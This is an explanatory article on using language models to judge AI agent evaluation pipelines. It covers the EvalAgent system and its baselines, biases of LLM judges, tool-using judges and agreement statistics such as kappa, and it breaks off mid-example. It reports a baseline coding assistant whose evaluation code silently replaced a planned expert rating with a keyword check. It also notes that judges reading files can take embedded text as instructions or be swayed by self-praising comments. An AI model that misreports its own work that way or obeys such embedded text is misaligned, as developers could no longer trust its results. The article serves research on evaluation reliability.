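# Language models as judges of LLM evaluation pipelines, and their agreement with human experts

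## What it means to evaluate an evaluation pipeline

In AI development, an evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and grades the output by some rule. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new version is better than the old one and whether to release it. Until recently people wrote these tests by hand, but language models can now write them from the system's source code and some records of it running. Someone then has to decide whether the test is any good, and developers increasingly use a second language model, called a meta-evaluator, to do this. The case for trusting a meta-evaluator depends largely on how often its verdicts match those of human experts.

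Bad evaluations do damage because a wrong score looks just like a right one. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around it, the same model scored 95%. Both changes happened at once, so the grading bugs don't account for the whole increase.

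### Agents, traces and graders

An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools, see the results and continue for many steps. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of 20 agents called AgentEvalBench. One of them searches for Hilton hotels. It consists of about 1,500 lines of code and has three tools, which search properties, calculate the cost of a booking and apply loyalty points. It also stores the user's earlier searches and preferences. A typical request is "Find Hilton hotels in Miami with pool amenities".

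While the agent works, logging software can record the inputs, tool calls, tool outputs and timings of each step. This record is the execution trace, which averages 245 events for the hotel agent. Traces matter because the final answer can mislead. A correct answer may come from faulty reasoning, and a failed run may include sensible recovery from an error that was not the agent's fault. OpenAI's *Trace grading* argues that a trace helps a developer see why an agent succeeded or failed, while a black-box test gives only the result. But a trace is incomplete too. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, meaning the state of the world after the run. A flight-booking agent may end its run by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

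Something then has to turn traces and outcomes into scores. Ordinary code can do it, by matching strings or checking that the agent called a certain tool. This is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it trips over valid answers that its author did not foresee. Human experts can do it too, slowly and at a price. In between sits the LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it with a short formula:

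$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the thing to judge, *C* is the context (usually a prompt with instructions and criteria), ⊕ joins the two into one input, and the model's probability function generates the evaluation *E* from that input. *E* can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a sentence of criticism. A change in the model, the input or the wording of the prompt can change the verdict, so each is a possible source of error. This kind of judge also works only from what is in *x* and *C*. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that these may lack the result of running some code, the state of a workspace, or the contents of a live web page. This is why there is a move towards judges with their own tools.

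An evaluation plan sets out what to measure, how to score it and which scenarios to use. The evaluation code loads the traces, applies each metric and stores the results. The evaluation pipeline consists of the plan, metrics, code and graders.

Someone ordering an evaluation of the hotel agent might ask for a plan to "evaluate how well hotel results match location, dates, and amenity requirements". One metric would be location matching, and Zhou and colleagues print two machine-written versions of it. In the better one, an LLM judge receives the user's query and the agent's reply, considers city, district and proximity, and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a reason. The other version looks for specific strings. If the query mentions both San Francisco and the financial district, a reply containing "financial district" scores 1 and a reply containing only "San Francisco" scores 0.5. Every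 other query scores 0, including the Miami request above, no matter which hotels the agent found. The generator had access to current documentation for the software libraries involved only when it wrote the better version.

### Three tasks with one name

"Meta-evaluation" in the literature covers three different tasks, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

The most common way to evaluate an evaluation pipeline is to test its LLM judge against human labels. Researchers run the judge on items that people have already graded and count the matches, treating the human labels as correct even if they are noisy. *EvalSense* (2026), a framework for choosing evaluation methods, uses the phrase "evaluate the evaluator" for this step, which existing pipelines often skip. Gu and colleagues list a dozen datasets built for it. One of the largest, LLMEval², has 2,553 samples, each with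 a question, two candidate answers and a human's preference between them.

A meta-judge evaluates another judge's verdicts. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, describe it as taking the original prompt, the model's answers and the judge's evaluation of them, then validating, correcting or criticising that evaluation. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), an actor responds, a judge assesses the response, and a meta-judge assesses the judge's assessment. People can also evaluate a judge's verdicts. For *Counsel* (2026), human annotators marked whether each LLM judge's critique of an agent run located the error correctly and reasoned well about it. Those annotations can train or test a meta-judge.

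The remaining task is judging a whole evaluation pipeline. The meta-evaluator reviews a plan and code that will produce verdicts later, on runs that may not have happened yet. A model could be very good at identifying which of two chatbot answers people prefer and still be poor at noticing that a metric in the plan was never implemented in the code.

The task also has no answer key. For the hotel agent, one engineer might measure location, dates and amenities. Another might focus on whether the agent applies loyalty points correctly, since a mistake there costs a customer money. A third might test what happens when a search returns no results. All three plans are defensible, and the best one depends on what the agent's owner needs to decide. The pipeline can't be calibrated against a known value either, because nobody has an independent measure of how good the agent is, and the evaluation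 was commissioned to provide one.

Two checks can serve as partial substitutes, though neither shows whether the chosen metrics were the right ones. Where users have rated an agent's outputs, a developer can check whether the generated scores follow the ratings. *AutoMetrics*, a system that generates metrics from small amounts of human feedback, combines its metrics by regression to maximize their correlation with that feedback. But prototypes often have few such ratings. A developer can also run the generated code. Eval@1 measures the share of generated evaluations that work and give meaningful results on the first attempt.

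Zhou and colleagues adopt a less demanding standard, which they call comparative validity. They ask which of two evaluations of the same agent is more useful under identical conditions, rather than whether an evaluation is correct. Their meta-evaluator, a language model with tools for reading files, compares the two on five dimensions and picks the better one. This is a sensible approach, but it can still favor a bad evaluation if the other is worse. They concede that deciding whether an evaluation is "good" is hard and subjective even for human experts.

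### EvalAgent, its baselines and its test bed

The evaluations they compare come from four simpler methods and from EvalAgent, a system that researchers at AWS AI Labs published in May 2026. EvalAgent runs on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is based on the view that coding assistants can already read code and write tests, and lack only the knowledge of what to measure and how. EvalAgent supplies this knowledge as "evaluation skills", packages that it loads at the stage where it needs them. Some are written procedures, and others are templates and reusable code, for instance for extracting the user's input from a trace. A third kind fetches current library documentation through a service called Context7, because libraries change faster than models are retrained.

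The pipeline has six stages:

1. *Planning.* EvalAgent reads the agent's source code and traces and writes a plan with a description of the agent, a few metrics with scoring rubrics, and test scenarios.
2. *Test cases.* It writes individual tests, each with a query, a category and the behaviour to expect. A developer can swap in another generator here.
3. *Instrumentation.* It adds a few lines to the agent so that the agent's steps get logged in a standard format, OpenTelemetry.
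4. *Trace collection.* The agent runs the test cases, and a processor strips the logs down to operation names, inputs and outputs, tool details and timing.
5. *Code.* EvalAgent turns the plan into Python: the metrics (some plain checks, some LLM judges), a main program that applies them, and a list of dependencies. It then runs the result.
6. *Reporting.* It writes up the scores, the likely causes of failures and recommendations in order of priority.

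The published comparisons test how well EvalAgent plans an evaluation and writes the code for it. They provide little evidence about how well it invents test cases, instruments an agent or writes a report. The researchers collected the traces beforehand and gave the same ones to every method that used traces. Reviewers had the agent's source code and traces as background, but they judged only the plans and the evaluation code.

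Each of the four baselines leaves out part of EvalAgent. B1 puts the agent's code, traces and the user's requirement into a single prompt and uses the code that the model returns, with no tools or retries. The other three use the same version of Claude Code as EvalAgent, with full access to files, shell and web search and up to 50 tool calls. B2 gets only the source code. B3 also gets the traces and writes evaluation code directly. B4 gets the traces and writes a plan before implementing it, which makes it EvalAgent without the skills.

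That last comparison is the most informative of the four, but it only compares a large bundle of guidance with almost none. B4 got one sentence of instruction for planning, which was to write an evaluation plan given the code and traces, and one sentence for coding. EvalAgent was prompted to choose two to four key metrics, each on a distinct aspect of behaviour, and to aim for 200 to 400 lines of code in two to four files. The comparison doesn't show how B4 would have done with a good paragraph of advice from an experienced engineer.

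The AgentEvalBench test bed contains 20 working agents written in nine software frameworks. Zhou and colleagues count 14 application domains, but their inventory gives each of the 20 agents a different domain label, including data labelling, medical text, network switches and tic-tac-toe. The agents range from about 200 to 5,825 lines of code and have between zero and nine tools. The authors grade ten as simple, six as medium and four as hard. The collection includes no robots and no agents that work with images or sound.

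Each agent comes with five test scenarios and two requirements, one generic and one specific. The generic requirement is to evaluate the agent given its code and traces, and the evaluation method has to infer what matters. The specific requirement states what to evaluate, such as the correctness of the entities and diagnoses that the medical document processor extracts, or the correctness, efficiency and use of best practices in the code that the coding assistant writes. With two requirements for each of the 20 agents, there are 40 cases. Many of the published percentages are out of these 40, so each case counts for 2.5 percentage points.

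Other systems besides EvalAgent also generate evaluations. Shen, Hou and colleagues (2026) built *One-Eval* to test models rather than agents. It turns a plain-language request into a ready-to-run selection of existing benchmarks, and it produced a full plan without human edits for 84 of 100 requests. *AutoJudge* takes an execution trace, a taxonomy of things to look for and an output format, and builds a set of LLM judges with a final judge to combine their findings. The more recent *Trace2Eval* (2026) converts records of real coding-agent sessions into a benchmark of 129 tasks.

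### What goes wrong in generated evaluations

Zhou and colleagues report that coding assistants writing evaluations without special guidance tend to choose too many metrics, overbuild the code, and write code that departs from the plan. The counts below cover all 20 agents under the generic requirement, with Sonnet 4.5 writing the evaluations.

| | EvalAgent | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
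| Metric classes (mean) | 1.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Lines of code (mean) | 289 | 694 | 1,068 | 844 | 1,902 |
| Files (mean) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Evaluations with keyword scoring (of 20) | 4 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| Evaluations with an LLM judge (of 20) | 17 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Evaluations with test files that never run (of 20) | 0 | 3 | 19 | 12 | 15 |

The paper's headline figure of "12+ metrics" per agent is the average for B4 alone; the other baselines produced between five and seven. The complaint is more about what the extra metrics measured than how many there were. They tended to be operational, such as latency percentiles and token counts, which are easy to read off a trace but don't help the developer much in judging whether the agent did its job.

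The overbuilding is clearest in one case, an agent that answers questions about a city's events, restaurants and weather. B4 produced 22 files and 2,290 lines for it, while EvalAgent produced two files and 207 lines. EvalAgent's instructions set a length target and B4's did not, so the shorter code shows that the instruction worked but doesn't by itself show that the longer code was worse. The unused files are better evidence. In 11 of 20 cases B4 wrote a report generator that the main program never called, and in three it wrote a generator of reference answers that was also unused. The test files are more arguable, since many engineers would welcome unit tests even if nobody had run them yet.

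Departure from the plan is the most serious of the three, because it misleads anyone who trusts the plan. B4's 1,031-line plan for a career-advice agent called for review by a subject-matter expert on a scale of 1 to 5. No program can supply that on its own, and the code silently replaced it with a check for certain keywords. EvalAgent's plan for the same agent ran to 134 lines and named three metrics, and its code contained all three.

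One agent in AgentEvalBench is a trip planner that searches the web, scrapes travel pages and writes itineraries. B4's keyword metric matches each itinerary against a hard-coded list of 30 action verbs, so according to the paper, "the museum was closed" earns the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent's metric instead uses an LLM judge, which receives the itinerary and a list of what a complete one contains: research on the destination, local tips, restaurants, and a day-by-day schedule with timings.

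The table also shows keyword scoring in four of EvalAgent's own evaluations, and ten of the 15 B4 evaluations that used it had an LLM judge as well. So in most of these cases the unaided assistant mixed sound metrics with hollow ones, which is harder to catch than a pipeline that is hollow throughout. Code like the trip-planner metric can run cleanly and return different numbers for different itineraries, so running it may not expose the fault. A reviewer has to check the code against the plan, which took the human experts in this study an average of 68 minutes per case.

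## How a meta-evaluator compares two pipelines

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the meta-evaluator. It handles one case at a time, each consisting of an agent, a requirement and two rival evaluations of that agent, labelled A and B. The model decides which evaluation is better and gives its evidence.

### From two folders to a verdict

Some of the material is common to both sides: the agent's source code, its execution traces and the requirement. Each evaluation also has its own folder with the code and, if the method wrote one, the plan. The prompt casts the model as a "Comparative Meta-Evaluator", lists five dimensions with their weights, and warns against rewarding length. The model then works through these steps:

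1. It goes to the directory of each evaluation and looks at what is there.
2. It reads the plans and the code. It can also open the traces, to see what the agent really did.
3. For each dimension it answers "A wins", "B wins" or "tie".
4. It converts the answers into points out of 1.00.
5. It justifies each answer with evidence, names the overall winner and lists the differences that mattered most.

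Suppose one plan for the hotel agent includes a location-matching metric. The model can go from the plan to the code that implements the metric, see that the code recognises only San Francisco, and cite those lines as evidence. A judge that saw only the plan would miss the problem.

These steps do not require the model to run either program, so it can award the code quality points to an evaluation that crashes on launch. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure Eval@1 separately. The model is also given the weights before it judges, and it adds up the points itself. If it favours one pipeline overall, it could decide a close call on a heavily weighted dimension so that this pipeline wins. Hiding the weights and adding up the points with ordinary code would prevent this with almost no extra work.

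### The five rubrics

On each dimension, the model chooses A, B or a tie rather than giving a numerical grade. Each rubric defines what counts as a win for A, with the same conditions reversed for B, and what counts as a tie.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns a win | What counts as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment | 15% | Meeting a requirement that the rival misses or addresses less directly | Both meet it equally, or it is too generic to compare |
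| Metric relevance | 30% | Covering the essentials with less noise | Similar signal and noise, or trade-offs that balance out |
| Code quality | 25% | In order: correct metric logic, simpler organisation, clean implementation, readability | Both correct, with similar size, cleanliness and readability |
| Plan quality | 15% | In order: complete structure, complete definitions, conciseness, ease of understanding | Both complete, with similar length and readability |
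| Plan-code alignment | 15% | In order: metrics that match the plan, no mismatches, nothing missing, nothing unplanned | All metrics match, no mismatches, and missing or unplanned features within one of each other |

On requirement fulfilment, a focused implementation beats one with exhaustive additions. The tie rule seems to call for a tie when the requirement is generic, as it is in half of the 40 cases, so every set of 40 should have at least 20 ties. There were 21 against B4, the baseline that plans without EvalAgent's skills, when Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evaluations, but only four against B1, the single-prompt baseline. The model therefore picked a winner in at least 16 of the generic cases against B1. Perhaps B1's evaluations were bad enough to fail even a request as loose as "evaluate this agent", but the rule as written hardly allows for that explanation.

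Metric relevance, the dimension with the most weight, is about the signal-to-noise ratio of each pipeline's metrics. Signal means metrics that evaluate what matters for the goal, and noise means metrics that are trivial, redundant or distracting. For the hotel agent, a metric that checks dates is signal, while the 95th percentile of response times is probably noise unless the owner asked about speed. The model judges which set of metrics is more relevant rather than calculating a ratio, and if the two sets are tied, it chooses the one with clearer metric names.

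For code quality, the verdict depends mostly on the order of the criteria. An evaluation with correct metric logic beats one with even a single flaw, however tidy the flawed one is. The rubric doesn't cover the case where both have flaws. The model presumably then moves on to the next criterion, which favours fewer files and shorter code. Since flaws are common in generated evaluations, file count and code length may decide some of these verdicts.

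A plan can win on plan quality if it is as complete as the other plan and at least 50 lines shorter. Plans of more than 1,000 lines need a justification, and plans of more than 1,500 will probably lose to a shorter equivalent. Under the generic requirement, EvalAgent's plans averaged 134 lines and B4's averaged 584. With an average gap of 450 lines, B4 could hardly win or tie unless its plan was clearly more complete.

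Plan-code alignment comes closest to something a reviewer can simply check. The career-advice evaluation planned to use an expert's rating but implemented a keyword check, and that mismatch is enough for it to lose to a pipeline that follows its plan. However, the rubric contradicts itself in close cases. If A has no unplanned features and B has one, A meets a condition for winning, but the two are also "within one" of each other, which is a condition for a tie. Longer plans are also at a disadvantage because there are more items the code can fail to implement. An evaluation that implements 11 of 12 planned metrics loses to one that implements two of two.

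Zhou and colleagues added the warning about length because verbosity is a poor proxy for quality. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, a bias that Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, describe as well documented. But Zhou and colleagues also encourage the model to prefer brevity. They call conciseness "a virtue", ask which evaluation a developer would maintain, and list as red flags 20 or more metrics, code twice as long as necessary, and a plan of more than 1,500 lines. All five rubrics also favour brevity to some extent. That preference is fair when the extra code is unused, like B4's report generators. It is harder to defend when the longer evaluation tests something that the shorter one leaves out. EvalAgent's own instructions also favour brevity.

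### Turning five verdicts into a winner

The winner of a dimension gets its full weight in points, and a tie gives each side half:

$$P_A = \sum_{d} w_d \, r_d, \qquad r_d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if A is better} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are level} \\ 0 & \text{if B is better} \end{cases}$$

*P_A* is A's total, the sum runs over the dimensions, *w_d* is the weight of dimension *d*, and *r_d* is A's result on it. The points for A and B add up to 1, so the pipeline with more than 0.5 wins.

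Suppose A has the better metrics and code, B has the better plan and follows it more faithfully, and the requirement is generic:

| Dimension | Verdict | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment | Tie | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Metric relevance | A wins | 0.30 | 0 |
| Code quality | A wins | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plan quality | B wins | 0 | 0.15 |
| Plan-code alignment | B wins | 0 | 0.15 |
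| **Total** | **A wins** | **0.625** | **0.375** |

Metric relevance and code quality together carry 55% of the weight, so an evaluation that wins both wins the case regardless of the other three verdicts. A would therefore still have won, by 0.55 to 0.45, if B had also taken requirement fulfilment.

Two dimensions were also enough to decide the winner in most of the real comparisons. With Sonnet 4.5 writing the evaluations, the meta-evaluator preferred EvalAgent to B4 in 36 of 40 cases. EvalAgent won metric relevance in 34 cases and code quality in 36, so it must have won both in at least 30, and winning both was enough to win overall. The overall result is therefore weak evidence of how well the meta-evaluator judged the plans.

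When pipelines A and B each win one of the two heavy dimensions and no dimension is tied, the pipeline that wins at least two of the other three wins overall. This is true whichever heavy dimension it won, so the difference between their weights, 30% and 25%, matters only when some dimension is tied.

Zhou and colleagues set the weights "heuristically", meaning by hand. They gave metric relevance the most weight because an irrelevant metric gives the developer nothing to act on, however well it is coded. Code quality comes second because developers won't adopt code that is wrong or bloated. The other criteria share the remaining 45% equally. These are sensible reasons for the order of the weights, but they don't determine the exact numbers. If every criterion had a weight of 20%, the two pipelines in the example above would tie at 0.5. A team that wants its evaluation plan to double as documentation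 for auditors might reasonably give the plan the most weight, and then B would win.

B1, B2 and B3 write no plan, so the meta-evaluator drops both plan dimensions in comparisons with them. The weights become 25% for requirement fulfilment, 40% for metric relevance and 35% for code quality. (Exact rescaling would give about 21%, 43% and 36%.) Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so if no dimension is tied, the pipeline that wins at least two dimensions wins the comparison, and the exact percentages don't affect the result.

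### Comparing instead of scoring

Zhou and colleagues have the meta-evaluator compare two evaluations rather than score each out of ten, because they consider relative judgments more reliable and less dependent on calibration. Someone choosing the better of two plans doesn't have to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently across 40 cases. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed a law of comparative judgment in 1927.

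Recent measurements support this, at least for ordinary LLM judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments to find out how finely such judges can tell AI systems apart. Scores vary partly because the systems differ, which is what a benchmark should pick up. They also vary because different judges favour different systems. With a single judge, adding test questions averages out much of the other noise but not this part, so reliability has a ceiling:

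$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

The term σ²ₛ is the variance due to the systems, and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance due to judges disagreeing about particular systems. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0.8 is the conventional threshold. When current models scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling lay between 0.798 and 0.929, depending on the question set. When judges instead chose between each system's answer and one from a fixed reference model, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

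The pairwise experiment was small, with four judges and 11 systems in the final calculation, and the 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1.000. Even the lower bound is above every ceiling for scoring, though only slightly above the highest. With the oldest systems removed, one pairwise estimate had a lower bound of 0.824, and current judges beat that on three of the four question sets when they gave scores. So comparison is probably more reliable than scoring, but a good question set and up-to-date judges narrow the gap considerably. These figures also describe rankings of chat systems over many questions, whereas a meta-evaluator has to judge two software folders for one agent.

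Comparing two systems can introduce order bias. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first rather than second. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias but doubles the number of judgments needed.

Style can also sway judges more when they compare two options than when they score each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one that the judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge then switched its preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when it scored each answer separately. Absolute scores could still detect a real difference. In another test, they reliably favoured an answer that followed formatting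 instructions over one that broke them in a confident tone. The judges were open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, much weaker than the strongest judges of 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over. For an evaluation pipeline, the equivalent of a confident tone might be polished documentation or an impressive folder structure.

Sources differ on whether scoring is safer than pairwise comparison. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also associates pairwise judging with being swayed by verbosity and tone, but it cites evidence that answers written to fool the judge do so more easily under scoring. It adds that pairwise comparison tends to agree better with humans.

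Another weakness is that judges asked to compare two answers usually pick a winner, even when they would score both the same. Tripathi and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, yet the same judges named winners when comparing pairs. On many questions with almost no difference in score, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

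Written conditions for a tie are a reasonable defence, and they seem to work best where they describe something concrete. Zhou and colleagues' meta-evaluator declared 21 ties against B4 on requirement fulfilment, which has the explicit rule about generic requirements, and two on metric relevance, where a tie depends on a general impression. This is only suggestive, because the two pipelines may have differed more in their metrics.

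Forcing a choice between two pipelines does more harm than forcing one between two chatbots, because the scoring formula ignores the margin of each win. A pipeline earns 0.30 points for winning on metric relevance, whether narrowly or by a wide margin. A pipeline that narrowly wins the two most heavily weighted dimensions therefore wins overall, even if it loses badly on the other three.

Comparing every pair of methods also takes more judgments than scoring each method. Five methods need five scores per case but ten comparisons, and 20 methods would need 190 comparisons. Sorting algorithms usually need fewer, but they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Tripathi and colleagues found violations of this rule in 7.6% of samples with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 10.8% with the smaller version. Zhou and colleagues made fewer comparisons by testing EvalAgent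 against each baseline and only a couple of pairs of baselines against each other. This is enough to show whether EvalAgent is ahead, but the order of the baselines must be partly inferred.

### A judge that opens the files

The meta-evaluator could also have been a single prompt with everything pasted in. Zhou and colleagues rejected this because one prompt doesn't allow for inspection in several steps. Checking a plan against code requires such steps, since what the model finds in one file determines which file it needs next. Length is a weaker argument against a single prompt, because B1's entire run, prompt included, used about 50,000 tokens on average, which is well within what current models accept.

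The classic evidence for such judges is *Agent-as-a-Judge*, which researchers at Meta and the Saudi university KAUST published in October 2024. The paper introduced DevAI, a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task asks for a script that generates images with hidden text. Its three requirements are that the script follows a certain blog post, that the images are 1080p and in the results folder, and that there are control images with the hidden word "FUTURE". Later requirements depend on earlier ones.

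Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted all the tasks. Three human experts then judged separately whether the agents had met each requirement, and any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The experts spent another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus, which became the reference for the AI judges.

When both judges had carefully collected records of the agents' work, the judge with tools matched the consensus on about 90% of requirements, averaged over the three coding agents, and an ordinary LLM judge matched it on about 70%. Without those records, the averages were 88% and 70%. Individual experts averaged 87%, even though they had helped to form the consensus.

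The researchers also added the judge's components one by one while it assessed OpenHands:

| Components | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Answering the question alone | 65.0% |
| + a map of the project's files | 76.0% |
| + reading files | 82.2% |
| + locating the relevant file | 90.4% |
| + retrieving passages from the agent's record | 90.2% |

Most of the benefit came from finding and opening the right file, which the meta-evaluator also does when it goes from a plan to the code. Adding components didn't always help. The researchers built a memory of past judgments but left it out of the best version because one wrong verdict led to others. They also dropped the planning component because it was unstable.

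The 70% is even less impressive when compared with a judge that always answers "no". According to the experts, OpenHands met 43% of the requirements, or 29% if a requirement counts only when its prerequisites are also met. Always answering "no" would agree with the experts 57% or 71% of the time, respectively. The ordinary judge agreed with the experts 60% of the time without the records and 71% with the records. For MetaGPT, which met even fewer requirements, always answering "no" would agree at least 78% of the time. The researchers warn that agreement rates can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other.

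Tools made the judge slower but hardly more expensive. Assessing everything took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 with tools, compared with 11 minutes and $29.63 for the ordinary judge. The ordinary judge couldn't select what to read, so it processed more text at a time, which added to its cost. The human experts needed 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour, and most AI engineers earn more than that rate.

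This is stronger evidence that a meta-evaluator can judge plan-code alignment than that it can judge metric relevance. DevAI's judge worked from requirements that people had written in advance, and it could check many of them by seeing whether a file existed or a script did a certain thing. Plan-code alignment can be checked in a similar way. For metric relevance, the judge can use tools to find out what a metric measures, but it still has to form an opinion about whether that was worth measuring.

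Later work suggests that tools help mainly when a judge has to look for evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that use tools or several rounds of checking with three that only reason, on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. The first group had no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and code, the best reasoning-only judge scored 67.7%. The best judge in the first group scored 66.7%, and the other four scored between 45% and 52%. The judges differed in their underlying models and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The benchmarks also supply both answers in full, whereas a judge has to open files to find evidence of a plan-code mismatch.

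A judge that takes many steps can go wrong at any of them. You et al. mention checking the wrong claim, retrieving weak evidence and misreading a tool's output. The verdict may then cite files and look well supported even though the steps behind it were faulty. Opening files also creates a security risk, because they may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. In meta-evaluation, another language model usually wrote the files, so a deliberate attack is unlikely. But generated code often contains many comments describing it as thorough, and these may influence the meta-evaluator when it reads them.

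## How agreement between raters is measured

To check a meta-evaluator, researchers ask human experts to judge the same pairs of pipelines and then compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. A judge that always gives the most common answer can score well on this measure, as the DevAI example showed, so statisticians have developed coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. These coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement, and when one verdict is much more common than the others, the same data can give 0.23 with one coefficient and 0.80 with another.

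### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who reported on a questionnaire, and again in an interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. Sixty-one said yes both times and 25 said no both times, so raw agreement was 86 out of 94, or 91.5%.

Some of those matches would have occurred even if the two sets of answers had been unrelated. About 67% of the children said yes on the questionnaire and 71% in the interview. Multiplying these shares gives 48% who would say yes both times by chance, and multiplying the shares of "no" answers gives another 9% who would say no both times. Unrelated answers would therefore have matched for about 57% of the children.

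Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all correct for this with the same formula:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is observed agreement, such as the children's 91.5%, and *p_e* is chance agreement, such as their 57%. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the children, the coefficient is (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.80.

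That result is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. With *q* categories, its chance term is

$$p_e = \sum_{k=1}^{q} p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

where *p₁ₖ* and *p₂ₖ* are the shares of items that the first and second rater put in category *k*. In words: for each category, multiply one rater's share by the other's, then add up the products. This is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own habits but neither one's verdict on an item had any connection with the other's.

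### Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to any fixed number of ratings per item in 1971, building on a two-rater coefficient called Scott's pi. Observed agreement becomes the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. With three raters, an item counts as 1 if all of them agree, 1/3 if two agree and one differs (because only one of the three pairs matches), and 0 if all three differ. The chance term uses the raters' combined habits:

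$$p_e = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

Here *p̄ₖ* is the share of all raters' ratings that fall in category *k*. Its square is the probability that two ratings drawn at random both fall in that category.

In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026), three emergency physicians reviewed the records of 117 patients and decided whether each had a valid reason for a urinary catheter. They were unanimous on 88 patients and split two to one on 29, so observed agreement was (88 + 29/3) / 117, or 0.835. About 11.7% of the verdicts were "inappropriate", which makes chance agreement 0.117² + 0.883², or 0.794. Fleiss' kappa is therefore only 0.20.

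*Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* notes that Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, also handles ordered or numerical ratings and items that some raters skipped.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters usually know which rating to give and guess only on some items, so they agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. The chance term is therefore the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability that the raters agree when that happens.

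The second probability is easy. Someone who guesses evenly among *q* categories matches the other rater with probability 1/*q*, whatever the other rater does. The probability of guessing is harder, since nobody can see which ratings were guesses. Gwet approximates it by how evenly the ratings spread over the categories:

$$P(\text{guess}) \approx \frac{\sum_k \bar{p}_k(1-\bar{p}_k)}{(q-1)/q}$$

The denominator is the largest value that the sum can take, so the result is 0 if all ratings fall in one category and 1 if every category is equally common. Multiplying by 1/*q* gives the chance term of AC1:

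$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \bar{p}_k(1-\bar{p}_k)$$

The formula multiplies each category's share of the ratings by the share that fell in the other categories, adds up these products, and divides the total by the number of categories minus one.

The approximation is the weak point of the derivation. An even spread of verdicts may mean that the raters were guessing, but it may also mean that A was really better in a third of the cases, B in another third, and the rest were ties. Gwet argues for the approximation mainly when one category is much more common than the others, in which case an even spread of verdicts would suggest a lot of guessing.

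### One table, two answers

Suppose two raters compare pipelines A and B in 100 cases, and pipeline A usually wins:

| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: A better** | 78 | 6 | 3 | 87 |
| **Rater 1: tie** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Rater 1: B better** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | 87 | 8 | 5 | 100 |

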